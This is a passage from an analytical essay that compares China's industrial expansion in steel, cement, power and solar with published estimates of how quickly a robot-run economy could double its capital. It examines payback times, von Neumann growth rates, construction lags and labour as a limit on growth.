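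Factories made up for much of the loss. By August 2026 manufacturing took 52% of China's steel, according to S&P Global's *China's manufacturing steel demand set to rise in 2026 led by exports* (2026). Many of the products are exported, so Chinese steelmakers now depend on foreign demand for steel goods as well as for steel, and trade barriers threaten both kinds of export. Total demand will still fall slightly in 2026 because construction is shrinking faster than manufacturing is growing, according to SteelOrbis' *China's steel demand to drop slightly in 2026*. The property industry's steel use is likely to fall by another 30 to 40 million tonnes between 2026 and 2030, according to SteelOrbis' *China sees steel demand at 980-1,030 million mt*.

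Cement makers sell almost entirely to builders at home, so they had no such replacement. The slump also weakened the system that had paid for much of the construction. Local governments' income from land sales has roughly halved since 2021, and the land that their companies pledged as collateral for loans has lost value.

China's productive capital grew 13.2% in 2010, the highest rate since at least 1985, and 6.3% in 2025, according to OECD estimates in CEIC's *China GDP*. At the 2025 rate, the stock would take about eleven years to double.

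## Estimates of how fast a robot economy would double

China's capital stock doubled every 6.0 years between 2000 and 2015. Most estimates of a robot economy's doubling time range from a few months to a few years. They are much shorter because they assume that machines can do all physical work, including building the factories that make more machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but according to Denain and Rivière, most humanoid robots still couldn't do much useful work in April 2026.

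Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects capable robots to follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. An AI that could do every job people can do remotely could also control a machine. Suitable machines have existed for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Industrial arms are stronger and more precise than human ones, but engineers had to program each movement in advance. This is a good argument that robots could weld, lift and assemble, but weaker evidence that they could keep a blast furnace running for years without people.

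Binder doesn't think automation has to be complete. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one. That holds only if they can learn the task and live near enough to do it.

### Payback times

The simplest way to estimate a doubling time is to calculate how long a machine takes to earn back its cost. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, used this approach in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and ran day and night could produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in months. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he put the price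 of an advanced AI chip at about $30,000. If the chip did work worth $100 an hour, it would pay for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

Today's prices are too low for this purpose, as Shulman acknowledges, because manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over many years of production. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover that $100 billion from one year's sales, it would have had to charge about 2.4 times as much. At that price the chip would take a month to pay for itself.

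Shulman applies the same reasoning to energy. In sunny places, the best solar panels return the energy used to make them in about eight months. Another tenfold improvement, which Shulman thinks is within physical limits, would let energy supply double in about a month. Such speeds are possible in nature, where cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours using sunlight and duckweed in a couple of days.

The interviewer objected to Shulman that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that much of the difference comes from the effort of finding food, and that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks. But a bacterium needs only light and simple chemicals, whereas an industrial economy has to mine and smelt materials and ship them between thousands of specialised plants. The comparison with organisms is therefore better evidence about what physics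 allows than about the speed of the first robot factories. Shulman grants that someone who thought solar panels and robots were already near their technical limits could argue for a doubling time of one, two or even four years.

Forethought estimated how fast a robot economy would double at first, assuming today's physical technology and cheap AI labour. One of its two estimates compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and machines. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would take about two years to add as much value as that capital is worth.

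The published note gives both figures in billions, which must be a mistake, because American businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts Binder published in 2026. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio. A summary table in the note also inverts the ratio, since value added divided by capital gives a growth rate, not a doubling time.

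Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. The calculation ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half of production costs, but automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought expects this to matter more. Better management by AI might also raise productivity two to four times. These adjustments bring the estimated doubling time down to a year or less.

The calculation has errors in both directions. If all the output immediately became new capacity that also started producing, a payback time of 2.1 years would mean a doubling time of only 1.4 years. Other errors make the estimate too short, because the value that manufacturers add includes goods such as clothes and toys, which can't be used to expand production, and their plant excludes the mines and power stations that supply them.

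Forethought also estimates the doubling time by comparing a humanoid robot's earnings with its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But if factory owners now spread the cost of a plant over ten years, and the number of robots doubles every year, the plant's contribution to the price of each robot rises about tenfold, and rushing construction adds more. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

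The two estimates agree closely only after adjustments, most of which are judgements, so their agreement offers limited reassurance. Before adjustment they differ fivefold, at two years and five months. Forethought trusts the earnings-based estimate less, and its appendix ends with a more cautious range of "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, robots would multiply a thousandfold in about four and a half years, instead of ten at a constant growth rate. Solar prices have similarly fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which halves them about every three doublings. However, solar costs may have fallen simply with time rather than because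 output grew, and robot costs could do the same.

### The von Neumann growth rate

A factory's payback time does not account for its suppliers. Binder's calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes them, using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries bought from the others.

The calculation starts with the materials each industry uses up, such as how many cents' worth of ore, coal and electricity mills buy to make a dollar's worth of steel. These numbers form a grid called A. Binder then works out how many dollars' worth of each kind of building and machine an industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and calls this grid B. It covers about $34 trillion of capital, including public roads, water systems and power stations. A third grid, D, holds the yearly cost of replacing what wears out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value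 in a year and buildings 2–4%.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, all output goes into materials, replacements or new capital:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The last term is the new capital that all industries need to grow at the rate g. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest g that balances this equation. Its reciprocal, 1/g, is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix.

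In a hypothetical economy with a single product, each unit of yearly output uses up 0.4 units of materials, needs 1 unit of capital and wears out 0.1 units of that capital. That leaves 0.5 units to add to a capital stock of 1, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. This is the same savings calculation as in the Chinese case, but with a savings rate of 100%.

When an economy makes many products, its growth rate also depends on how much of each it makes. An economy that made mostly films and haircuts would have little to build factories with. The solution to the equation therefore includes the mix of products that grows fastest.

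| Industry | Share of American output today | Share at the fastest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Steel and other primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

These shares use today's prices, which would change greatly during such a shift. They still show that heavy industry would dominate the fastest-growing economy, with machinery's share at sixteen times its current level and primary metals' share at eleven times.

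Binder estimates that the American economy could grow at a rate of 0.61 a year if labour were free and plants kept their present hours. These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, or 1.1 years in this case. A cruder calculation for 18 rich countries gives an average of 0.54 a year, after leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are distorted. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

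Binder found no reliable Chinese tables but expects somewhat faster growth in China, because its industry uses more labour and less machinery for a given output. But as a rough check, the capital-output ratio that Bai and colleagues estimated for 2000 to 2005 implies a growth rate of about 0.5 a year if all output is reinvested, which is within the range for the rich countries.

### From ten months to two years

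Binder then adds the costs and delays that a real economy would face. The growth rates in this table are for plants that run around the clock except for ordinary maintenance and tool changes. The last column is for plants that run every hour of the week, which is a theoretical limit.

| Step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time, around the clock | Doubling time, never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
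| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Add the cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Add dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Add construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Add ordinary saving | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The cost of robots and computing slows growth very little in this calculation. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees and that one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, supplies the intelligence of about 130. The figure of 130 is very uncertain, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of ten thousand. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises to a year and a half.

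Mining gets more expensive as companies use up the best deposits. Binder assumes that mines and wells will need twice as much capital for each unit of output, which lowers the growth rate to 0.70 a year. Iron ore adds little to this increase, because even poor deposits are rich in iron. Oil is the main problem. Building twice today's capital stock would use up most of the remaining oil that is cheap to extract, and there isn't enough to build five times today's stock. An economy that ran entirely on electricity from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, would grow at 0.45 a year instead of 0.79. With nuclear power, it would grow at 0.50. The solar figure is too optimistic, because four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running through the night.

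The largest reduction comes from consumption. Binder uses a standard economic model, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which people weigh consuming now against having more later:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ measures people's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. If ρ is small, people save about 1/η of output. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the average estimate of η was 1.35, which would lower the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.44 and give a doubling time of 1.6 years. Binder's own, more cautious illustration gives 2.2 years.

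Rivalry could push saving higher. Suppose two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, after two years the first will produce about twice as much as the second. Governments that feared falling behind would have a strong reason to hold consumption down. China's consumption fell to 48% of output in 2010 without such a rivalry.

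### Construction lags

A plant that takes longer to build ties up materials that could have been making more capital. Binder illustrates the effect with an economy that has one product. Each unit of working capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and these start working after a fixed lag. The capital that starts work today therefore comes from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. At a growth rate of g, that economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−g × lag), so:

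g = a × e^(−g × lag)

Since g appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a value, work out the right-hand side and use the result as the next guess. With a = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a first guess of 0.8 leads to 0.54, then 0.61, and the guesses settle at about 0.59.

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Capital waiting to start, as share of working capital |
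|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years | 0% |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.0 years | 18% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 35% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.8 years | 112% |

Lengthening the lag from six months to two years makes the doubling time only about 1.6 times as long, because a delay matters less when the economy is growing more slowly. But long lags also limit the gains from better machines. Doubling *a* to 1.6 halves the doubling time if there is no lag, but with a two-year lag it cuts the doubling time only from 1.8 years to 1.3.

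The lag in the equation is about half the construction time because builders commit materials gradually, so a half-year lag corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build.

Binder cites Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which human crews built in 168 days with existing methods, as an example of current best practice for a large industrial plant. Most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could cut this to three to six months, but the calculation above uses a more cautious average lag of six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

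Denain and Rivière count eight months from breaking ground to making trial cars at Shanghai. That is a fairer measure, since a finished building produces nothing until its machines work. They found that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months. Shanghai's builders could also buy steel and machinery from an economy far larger than the project. If every industry were doubling each year, all the suppliers would be short of capacity at the same time.

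### Faster methods

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes that robots copy the methods American industry used in 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In a robot economy labour would be cheap and capital scarce, so the economy would grow faster with other methods. With methods reoptimised for those conditions, Binder's central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months, before allowing for consumption.

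Some of the improvement comes from removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. With fast construction, that alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, and it is the change Binder trusts most. Another gain comes from bringing average plants up to the standard of the best ones. A third comes from building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten.

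Older production methods can also raise a robot economy's growth rate. Over seventy years, American companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each unit of output. Binder found that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy more than halved between 1947 and 2017. A robot economy could make steel the 1947 way, with fifty workers and less machinery, instead of the 2017 way, with five workers and more machinery. When the model could choose among methods from five years for 97 products, the growth rate rose to between 1.7 and 1.8 with the other improvements included.

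These faster figures are much less certain than the one-year estimate. The limits on how cheaply companies could build short-lived machines are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on engineering data. Comparing a product from 1947 with one from 2017 is also difficult because quality has changed.

Binder's later work on energy suggests that technology could eventually allow much faster doubling. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that solar panels designed to last only one year, together with their power lines and storage, could generate the energy used to build them in roughly ten days. When the factories that make the panels are included, the energy supply could double in two to three weeks. This supports Shulman's view of what is physically possible, but the design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large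 scale, and robots and chips might take longer to copy than panels.

### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates assume an economy already has the right mix of industries. Today's rich economies make too few machine tools and too many consumer goods and services, so their first doubling would take longer. To estimate how much longer, Binder divides the American economy into 71 industries and calculates the quickest route to the fastest-growing mix. The calculation limits each industry's output to what its plants can make and keeps consumption at or above today's level.

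Electricity and other utilities are the best guide to the size of the whole economy in this model, because every industry needs energy. The figures in the table are for an economy where people save half of output and plants run around the clock.

| Average construction lag | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
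| One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |

Machinery and metals double within months, because their output is small compared with what fast growth would need. Energy takes longest to double because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Once the mix of industries has shifted, growth approaches the steady rate. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, since the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

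Converting existing factories greatly increased wartime production, but in Binder's model it shortens the first doubling by a few months at most. Most existing capital is housing, shops and offices, or is making things that people still need.

The calculation finds the best possible route, as if a single planner knew in advance how much of everything the economy would need. Real investors make mistakes, as Chinese polysilicon makers did when they built far too little capacity in the mid-2000s and far too much after 2020. A robot economy would probably have similar shortages and gluts, and each would add to the 4.3 years. Binder also notes that investors might take time to start moving their money. But companies may automate much of their production before AI can replace every worker, which would shorten the transition.

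### How many robots by 2030

Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, forecast robot production directly. They suppose that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited, and estimate how many humanoids factories could be making each year by the end of 2030. Applying wartime growth multipliers gives 10 to 30 million a year. Their own estimate, based on factory building times and parts supply, is lower.

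| Humanoids made per year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | plausible, if parts makers expand aggressively |
| over 15 million | only if things go unusually well |

Output would have to double about every seven months to grow from 16,000 robots in 2025 to between 5 and 10 million in 2030. Most of those doublings would happen while output was still tiny, as in the early solar industry.

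The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought those reducers. On current plans, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They consider a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible if demand surges. Factory space is a smaller constraint. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which about 40,000 construction workers could build.

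This helps explain why Shulman's figure for robots is so much higher. Car factories make over 60 million cars a year, and in the 2023 interview Shulman calculated that a billion human-sized robots would weigh the same in total. That is correct if each robot weighs roughly 90 kilograms. But a billion humanoids would need about 6 billion planetary reducers, one of the scarce types, and the world makes about 3 million a year. The car industry would have to learn to make them at 2,000 times the current world output.

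One participant in Asterisk's discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects a much slower rollout, with 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Companies would first have to build factories and win approval from regulators. Waymo already has working self-driving cars but will still need years to replace most taxi drivers.

This view is closer to Epoch AI's than it seems. If companies made 7.5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and doubled output every year after that, the world would have 100 million about six years after the surge in demand began, and a billion after nine or ten. The forecast leaves out any help from the robots and assumes ordinary engineers and managers run the factories.

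### Chips

Another objection is that chip factories would hold back the rest of the economy. They take years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years and a chip plant took three years to build, chipmakers would need more than four times their operating capacity under construction to keep pace.

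Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small fraction of the capital a robot economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, so such an economy could build far more chip plants than it needed at the time. Binder conceded that the analysis might hide a chip shortage by counting chips as part of a broader industry, and that growth could slow sharply, though probably not for long, if the economy needed a thousand times as much computing.

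Shulman answers that chipmakers choose to expand slowly because they fear demand will disappear before a new plant pays for itself, and because they struggle to hire and train engineers. Neither reason would apply with near-certain demand and AI engineers.

The reply is convincing for an economy that is already growing steadily, since paying for extra chip plants would take little from other industries. It is less convincing for the first few years. Polysilicon was also a small industry, yet its shortage in the mid-2000s slowed solar installations until new plants opened, despite high prices. If AI firms had already bought most of the available chips when capable robots arrived, robot makers would have to outbid them or wait for new plants.

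## Which of China's doubling times a robot economy could beat

Binder calculates that every industry in a robot economy would double at the same rate once the economy had settled into its fastest-growing mix of industries. After allowing for construction lags, the doubling time is 1.2 years if people reinvest everything and 2.2 years with ordinary saving. China's steel, cement and power industries each took more than 2.2 years to double even in their fastest five years, while its solar cell industry doubled in less than 1.2 years.

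The table shows how much capacity, as a share of running capacity, builders would need to have under construction at those speeds if plants took as long to build as they did in China.

| Industry | Building time in China | Fastest five-year doubling time in China | Under construction at that pace | Needed to double in 2.2 years | Needed to double in 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 1.25 years | 5.5 years | 17% | 48% | 106% |
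| Power stations | 2 years | 4.9 years | 33% | 88% | 217% |
| Steel, small mills | 1.5 years (assumed) | 3.4 years | 36% | 60% | 138% |
| Steel, large coastal mills | 3.5 years | 3.4 years | 104% | 201% | 655% |
| Solar cells | 6 months | 8 months | 68% | 17% | 33% |

If large steel mills took as long to build as they did in China, an industry made up of them that doubled every 1.2 years would need more than six times its running capacity under construction. Binder assumes that a large plant takes only about a year to build. Robots would therefore have to halve China's building time for power stations, and cut it by more than two thirds for large steel mills, for the faster estimate to hold in those industries.

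### Power

Estimates for a robot economy are closest to China's record in power. China's electricity generation doubled in 5.1 years at its fastest, from 2002 to 2007. In Binder's model of the American economy, the first doubling of energy output takes 4.3 years if people save half of output, plants run around the clock and construction lags average half a year. If people save 30%, it takes 5.3 years. China invested about 40% of its output during its boom, so an automated United States investing at that rate would take about as long as China did.

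The second doubling is clearly quicker than China's. In the model, it takes 2.3 years when people save half of output, because the economy has by then built the factories that make generators, panels and cables. China's electricity generation rose by only 76% in the eight years after 2007.

The United States would also start from a higher base. It generates about 4,400 TWh a year, roughly ten times as much per person as China did in 2002. Doubling that in 4.3 years means adding about 1,000 TWh of annual generation each year, which is about what the power stations China opened in 2025 can produce. Human crews have therefore already built at this pace for one year, but a robot economy would have to sustain it for four years and find a use for the electricity. Doubling the world's generation in the same time would require adding about seven times as much each year.

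Much of the model's speed comes from longer working hours. At plants' present hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even if new plants started working the moment investors paid for them. Running factories through the night requires electricity that solar panels could supply only with a great deal of storage.

### Steel

In Binder's model, American metals output doubles within months, while China's steel output took 3.4 years to double at its fastest. Metals make up only 0.6% of American output, so the economy could give the industry several times its present share of machinery and builders while taking little from other industries. But the doubling within months comes from the version of the model with no construction lags. If mills took a year and a half to build, doubling output every six months would require seven times as much capacity under construction as in operation.

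The United States makes about 80 million tonnes of steel a year, so doubling its output would mean adding about as much as China added in 2005. American mills already make most of their steel from scrap, and its supply can't be doubled at will, so most of the extra steel would have to be made from ore. That would take about 130 million tonnes of ore a year and some 30 million tonnes of coke, more than twice what American coke ovens now produce. Mines could probably provide the ore, since they increased their annual supply to China by about 190 million tonnes between 2000 and 2004. Coke ovens and blast furnaces would take longer to build, and even China needed well over a year for most of them.

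Ore becomes a harder problem if the whole world expands at once. A new mine takes about two and a half years to build, after nearly two years of planning and permits. Output could still double in less time than that. If the economy doubled every year and mines took three years to build, companies could open enough mines to raise output eightfold every three years. They could afford to, because mining is only about 1% of American output, according to Binder. But they would have to start building three years before steelmakers needed the ore, based on a forecast of eightfold demand.

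Existing mills could supply some of the first increase in steel output. The world had 2,445 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity in 2025 and used 76% of it, according to the OECD. Running every mill at full capacity would raise world output by about 32%, but mills need repairs, and the world's best utilisation rate this century was about 85%. Reaching that rate again would add about 220 million tonnes, or 12%. Nearly all of this usable slack is outside China, where mills run at about 69% of capacity. Some of these mills are idle because they lack cheap power or ore, so they might not restart quickly.

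Steelmakers are preparing for very little growth. The OECD counts 46.7 million tonnes of capacity under way worldwide for 2026 to 2028, about 2% of current capacity, and another 92.1 million tonnes in planning. About half of the combined total is electric arc furnaces, which do not need coke but do need scrap or iron made from ore at another plant.

A country that could buy ore abroad could probably beat China's 3.4-year doubling time for steel once robots were building mills in about a year. The world could do so only if mining companies invested well before the demand appeared.

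### Cement

Cement is the easiest of China's heavy-industry records to beat, because demand held it back more than plant construction did. Output from modern kilns doubled every 1.9 years between 2000 and 2005, about three times as fast as total cement output did in its best five years. A robot economy would also need far more building work. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, construction's share of output is four times what it is in the United States today.

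Idle kilns would cover the first part of the increase. China could have made about 400 million tonnes more cement in 2025 than it did, a rise of nearly a quarter. After that, builders could build another standard kiln line in 12 to 18 months, even at the old Chinese pace.

Using the cement takes longer than making it. Crews have to clear sites, dig foundations, fix steel bars and pour concrete in stages. Concrete then hardens through a chemical reaction with water, and engineers normally specify the strength it must reach after 28 days. Extra workers can't speed up a step like this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman named such steps as a possible limit on growth, such as a crystal that needs a set number of days to grow or metal that needs time to cool, but he had not found one that would prevent fast growth.

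Waiting for concrete to cure would not prevent a doubling time of about a year either. If all new capital had to wait 28 days before starting work, the construction-lag formula gives a fall in growth from 0.8 a year to about 0.75, which lengthens the doubling time by less than three weeks. The real effect would be smaller, since machines don't need curing and crews can usually keep building while the concrete below them cures. Factories can also harden concrete parts with steam in about a day. A 28-day wait would matter a great deal if the economy were doubling every few weeks, which Binder and Shulman think technology might eventually allow.

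### Solar panels

A robot economy would have the least room to improve on China's record in solar manufacturing. Chinese solar cell output doubled every eight months between 2003 and 2008, faster than Binder's estimate for an economy using present methods. Between 2018 and 2023, when output was much larger, it still doubled about every 1.9 years, which is within the range of the estimates.

Solar factories could also double their output with almost no building. At the end of 2025, Chinese factories had the capacity to make 1.9 times as many modules, 2.1 times as many cells and 2.7 times as much polysilicon as they made that year. Some of the idle lines are out of date, but a buyer who urgently needed electricity would probably accept slightly less efficient panels.

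The early solar boom did depend on energy from outside the industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion* defines a system's energy payback time as the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. If a growing industry's panels have a payback time of P years and the installed total grows at a rate of g a year, the share of the panels' output needed to make new ones is:

g × P

An installed total that doubles every eight months grows at a continuous rate of 1.04 a year. At that rate, even if panels generated the energy used to make them in one year (their energy payback time), making new ones would take slightly more energy than all the existing panels produced. China's solar firms could grow that fast because coal plants powered their factories. A robot economy that ran on solar power alone could not use more energy to make panels than its existing panels produced. Today's best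 panels in sunny places have a payback time of eight months, so the energy supply could double in about five and a half months at best, if all of it went into making more panels. Shulman notes that rapid expansion lengthens payback times, because the energy used to build a factory is spread over fewer years of production.

### Is labour the brake?

Binder calls labour the critical brake on physical production, because nobody can manufacture workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes human labour as the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, and suggests that without this bottleneck output could double every few years or even months. Shulman explained to 80,000 Hours that if a country builds more factories without adding workers, each factory has fewer people to run it, so each new machine is worth less than the last and investors eventually stop buying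 them. If robots can do the work, this decline doesn't happen.

China is the nearest thing to a test of the idea that only a shortage of labour keeps economies from doubling every year. Hundreds of millions of people were willing to leave farming for factory and construction jobs, and even at the end of the boom migrants earned only a little over $2 an hour. Yet China's capital stock took 6.0 years to double, and even at its 2009 growth rate, the fastest of the boom, doubling would have taken 5.2 years. If the idea were right, China should have come much closer to doubling in a year.

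Although Chinese labour was cheap, workers still needed food and housing. Labour received about 52% of income, and consumption took between 48% and 62% of output. Robots would need far less. In Binder's calculation, the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate by only 7%.

The table shows how much this matters by applying the savings formula to China from 2000 to 2005 and changing only the share of output invested.

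| Share of output invested | Growth of capital per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (China, 2000–2005) | 13% | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 20% | 3.9 years |
| 75% | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 100% | 50% | 1.7 years |

China's record is therefore compatible with the estimates. Most of the gap between 5.7 years and Binder's 1.2 years comes from investing two fifths of output instead of all of it.

The comparison raises doubts about the middle of the range. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, less than half the 3.9 years in the table. The gap is partly because Binder's economy invests in plants that run around the clock, while much of China's investment went into homes and roads. Binder's figure also excludes spending to replace worn-out capital, which the table's 50% includes. A robot economy whose owners wanted better housing, or whose governments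 wanted new railways, would grow more like China than like Binder's model.

Another reply is that Chinese workers had little capital, on average a fifth as much as American workers in 2011. Because labour was plentiful and capital was scarce, new machines earned high returns, about 20% a year in the early 2000s, and firms kept buying them. This supports Shulman's mechanism. By official figures, China's economy doubled every 7.5 years, about twice as fast as the world economy does, and abundant labour is a good part of the reason.

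The end of the boom also fits the labour argument. After 2010, migrant employment grew much more slowly and returns on capital fell. *From rapid growth to slowdown* (2026), from CIIP, a policy group at Cambridge University, attributes China's growth from 1992 to 2007 to rising productivity in every sector and to workers moving into more productive sectors, a shift a country can make only once. But investment was also shifting towards housing and infrastructure after 2008, so we can't tell from the timing which change lowered returns.

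Demand is the hardest objection for the labour argument to answer. Chinese cement and power companies could have built faster, but they slowed because they already had enough capacity to meet demand. The steel mills, kilns and solar factories that sat idle in 2025 also lacked orders rather than workers. CleanTechnica's *China's First Build Is Ending, And The World Won't Repeat It* (2026) warns forecasters against treating a country's first round of building as permanent. Once people have housing, ports and power lines, they mostly need repairs and replacements.

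Binder has two answers. First, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is over three doublings, compared with about 2.7 for Chinese steel output during its boom. Second, a rush by investors to build robots and factories would raise prices and lead owners to restart idle plants. Both answers are reasonable, but the second depends on investors believing, as Chinese steelmakers did in 2012, that somebody will eventually buy what the new factories make.

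China may be a better guide to the start of an industrial expansion than to its later stages. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, describes three phases: AI directing human workers, then self-replicating machines, then manufacturing with atomic precision. Shulman described the first phase to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Untrained workers could wear headsets and follow an AI coach, and office workers who had lost their jobs could move to building sites. Shulman suggests that workers in poor countries might become five to ten times as productive, ignoring the time it takes to build new tools for them. China's boom also put inexperienced people into better-organised jobs, and their tools took years to arrive.

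### Land, capital and the tasks that remain

Sceptics argue that once labour was cheap, something else would limit output. Labour was cheap in Europe for most of the past thousand years, and the limit was farmland. In a robot economy the scarce input might be land, ore, energy or the machines themselves, and its price would rise until growth slowed.

China's experience with iron ore is mildly reassuring about raw materials. The price rose several-fold, but steelmakers kept building until they ran short of customers. Shulman adds that miners have so far managed to move to poorer ores by using better technology and more energy. Binder calculates that even giving up fossil fuels would slow growth but not stop it. Land is partly a political limit. Chinese officials could seize it cheaply, but a robot economy in a country with strong property rights might wait much longer for sites.

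A different argument concerns tasks that machines can't do. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that all depend on one another. If the tasks matter equally, output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ, as follows:

Y = (average of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, each task is a "weak link". With σ = 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the formula becomes much simpler:

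1/Y = average of 1/Yᵢ

Suppose production takes 20 tasks, and each starts at an output of 1. If machines raise the output of 19 of them tenfold, total output rises only 6.9-fold. Even if machines make the output of those 19 unlimited, total output can't pass 20. If, as Binder suggests, the people freed from those 19 tasks all moved to the last one, its output would rise twentyfold, raising the limit on total output from 20 to 400. So even this version of the weak-link argument leaves room for several doublings before output reaches the limit.

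Jones and Tonetti nevertheless find that growth speeds up very slowly. Twenty years into their simulation, output per person is only 4% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and after forty years it is 19% higher. Growth eventually reaches at least 5% a year, a rate at which output doubles in 14 years. They simulate one path in which machines take over every task and income becomes infinite in a finite time, one in which people keep a few tasks forever, and one in between. All three look much the same for the first 75 years.

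Those results depend on how fast machines take over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti calibrate to US history. They used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry companies had automated, and they describe that step as the weakest part of a very preliminary paper. Binder instead assumes that AI can already do every task, so neither forecast is strong evidence against the other. Slow growth is a reasonable expectation if automation spreads at its historical pace, but not if AI will match people at every job within a few years.

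Recent AI progress makes the historical pace look too slow, at least for work on computers. AI systems have proved long-open mathematical results, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. There has been much less progress on physical work. Even if a robot could do 95% of the jobs at a blast furnace, the mill would still need people for the rest.

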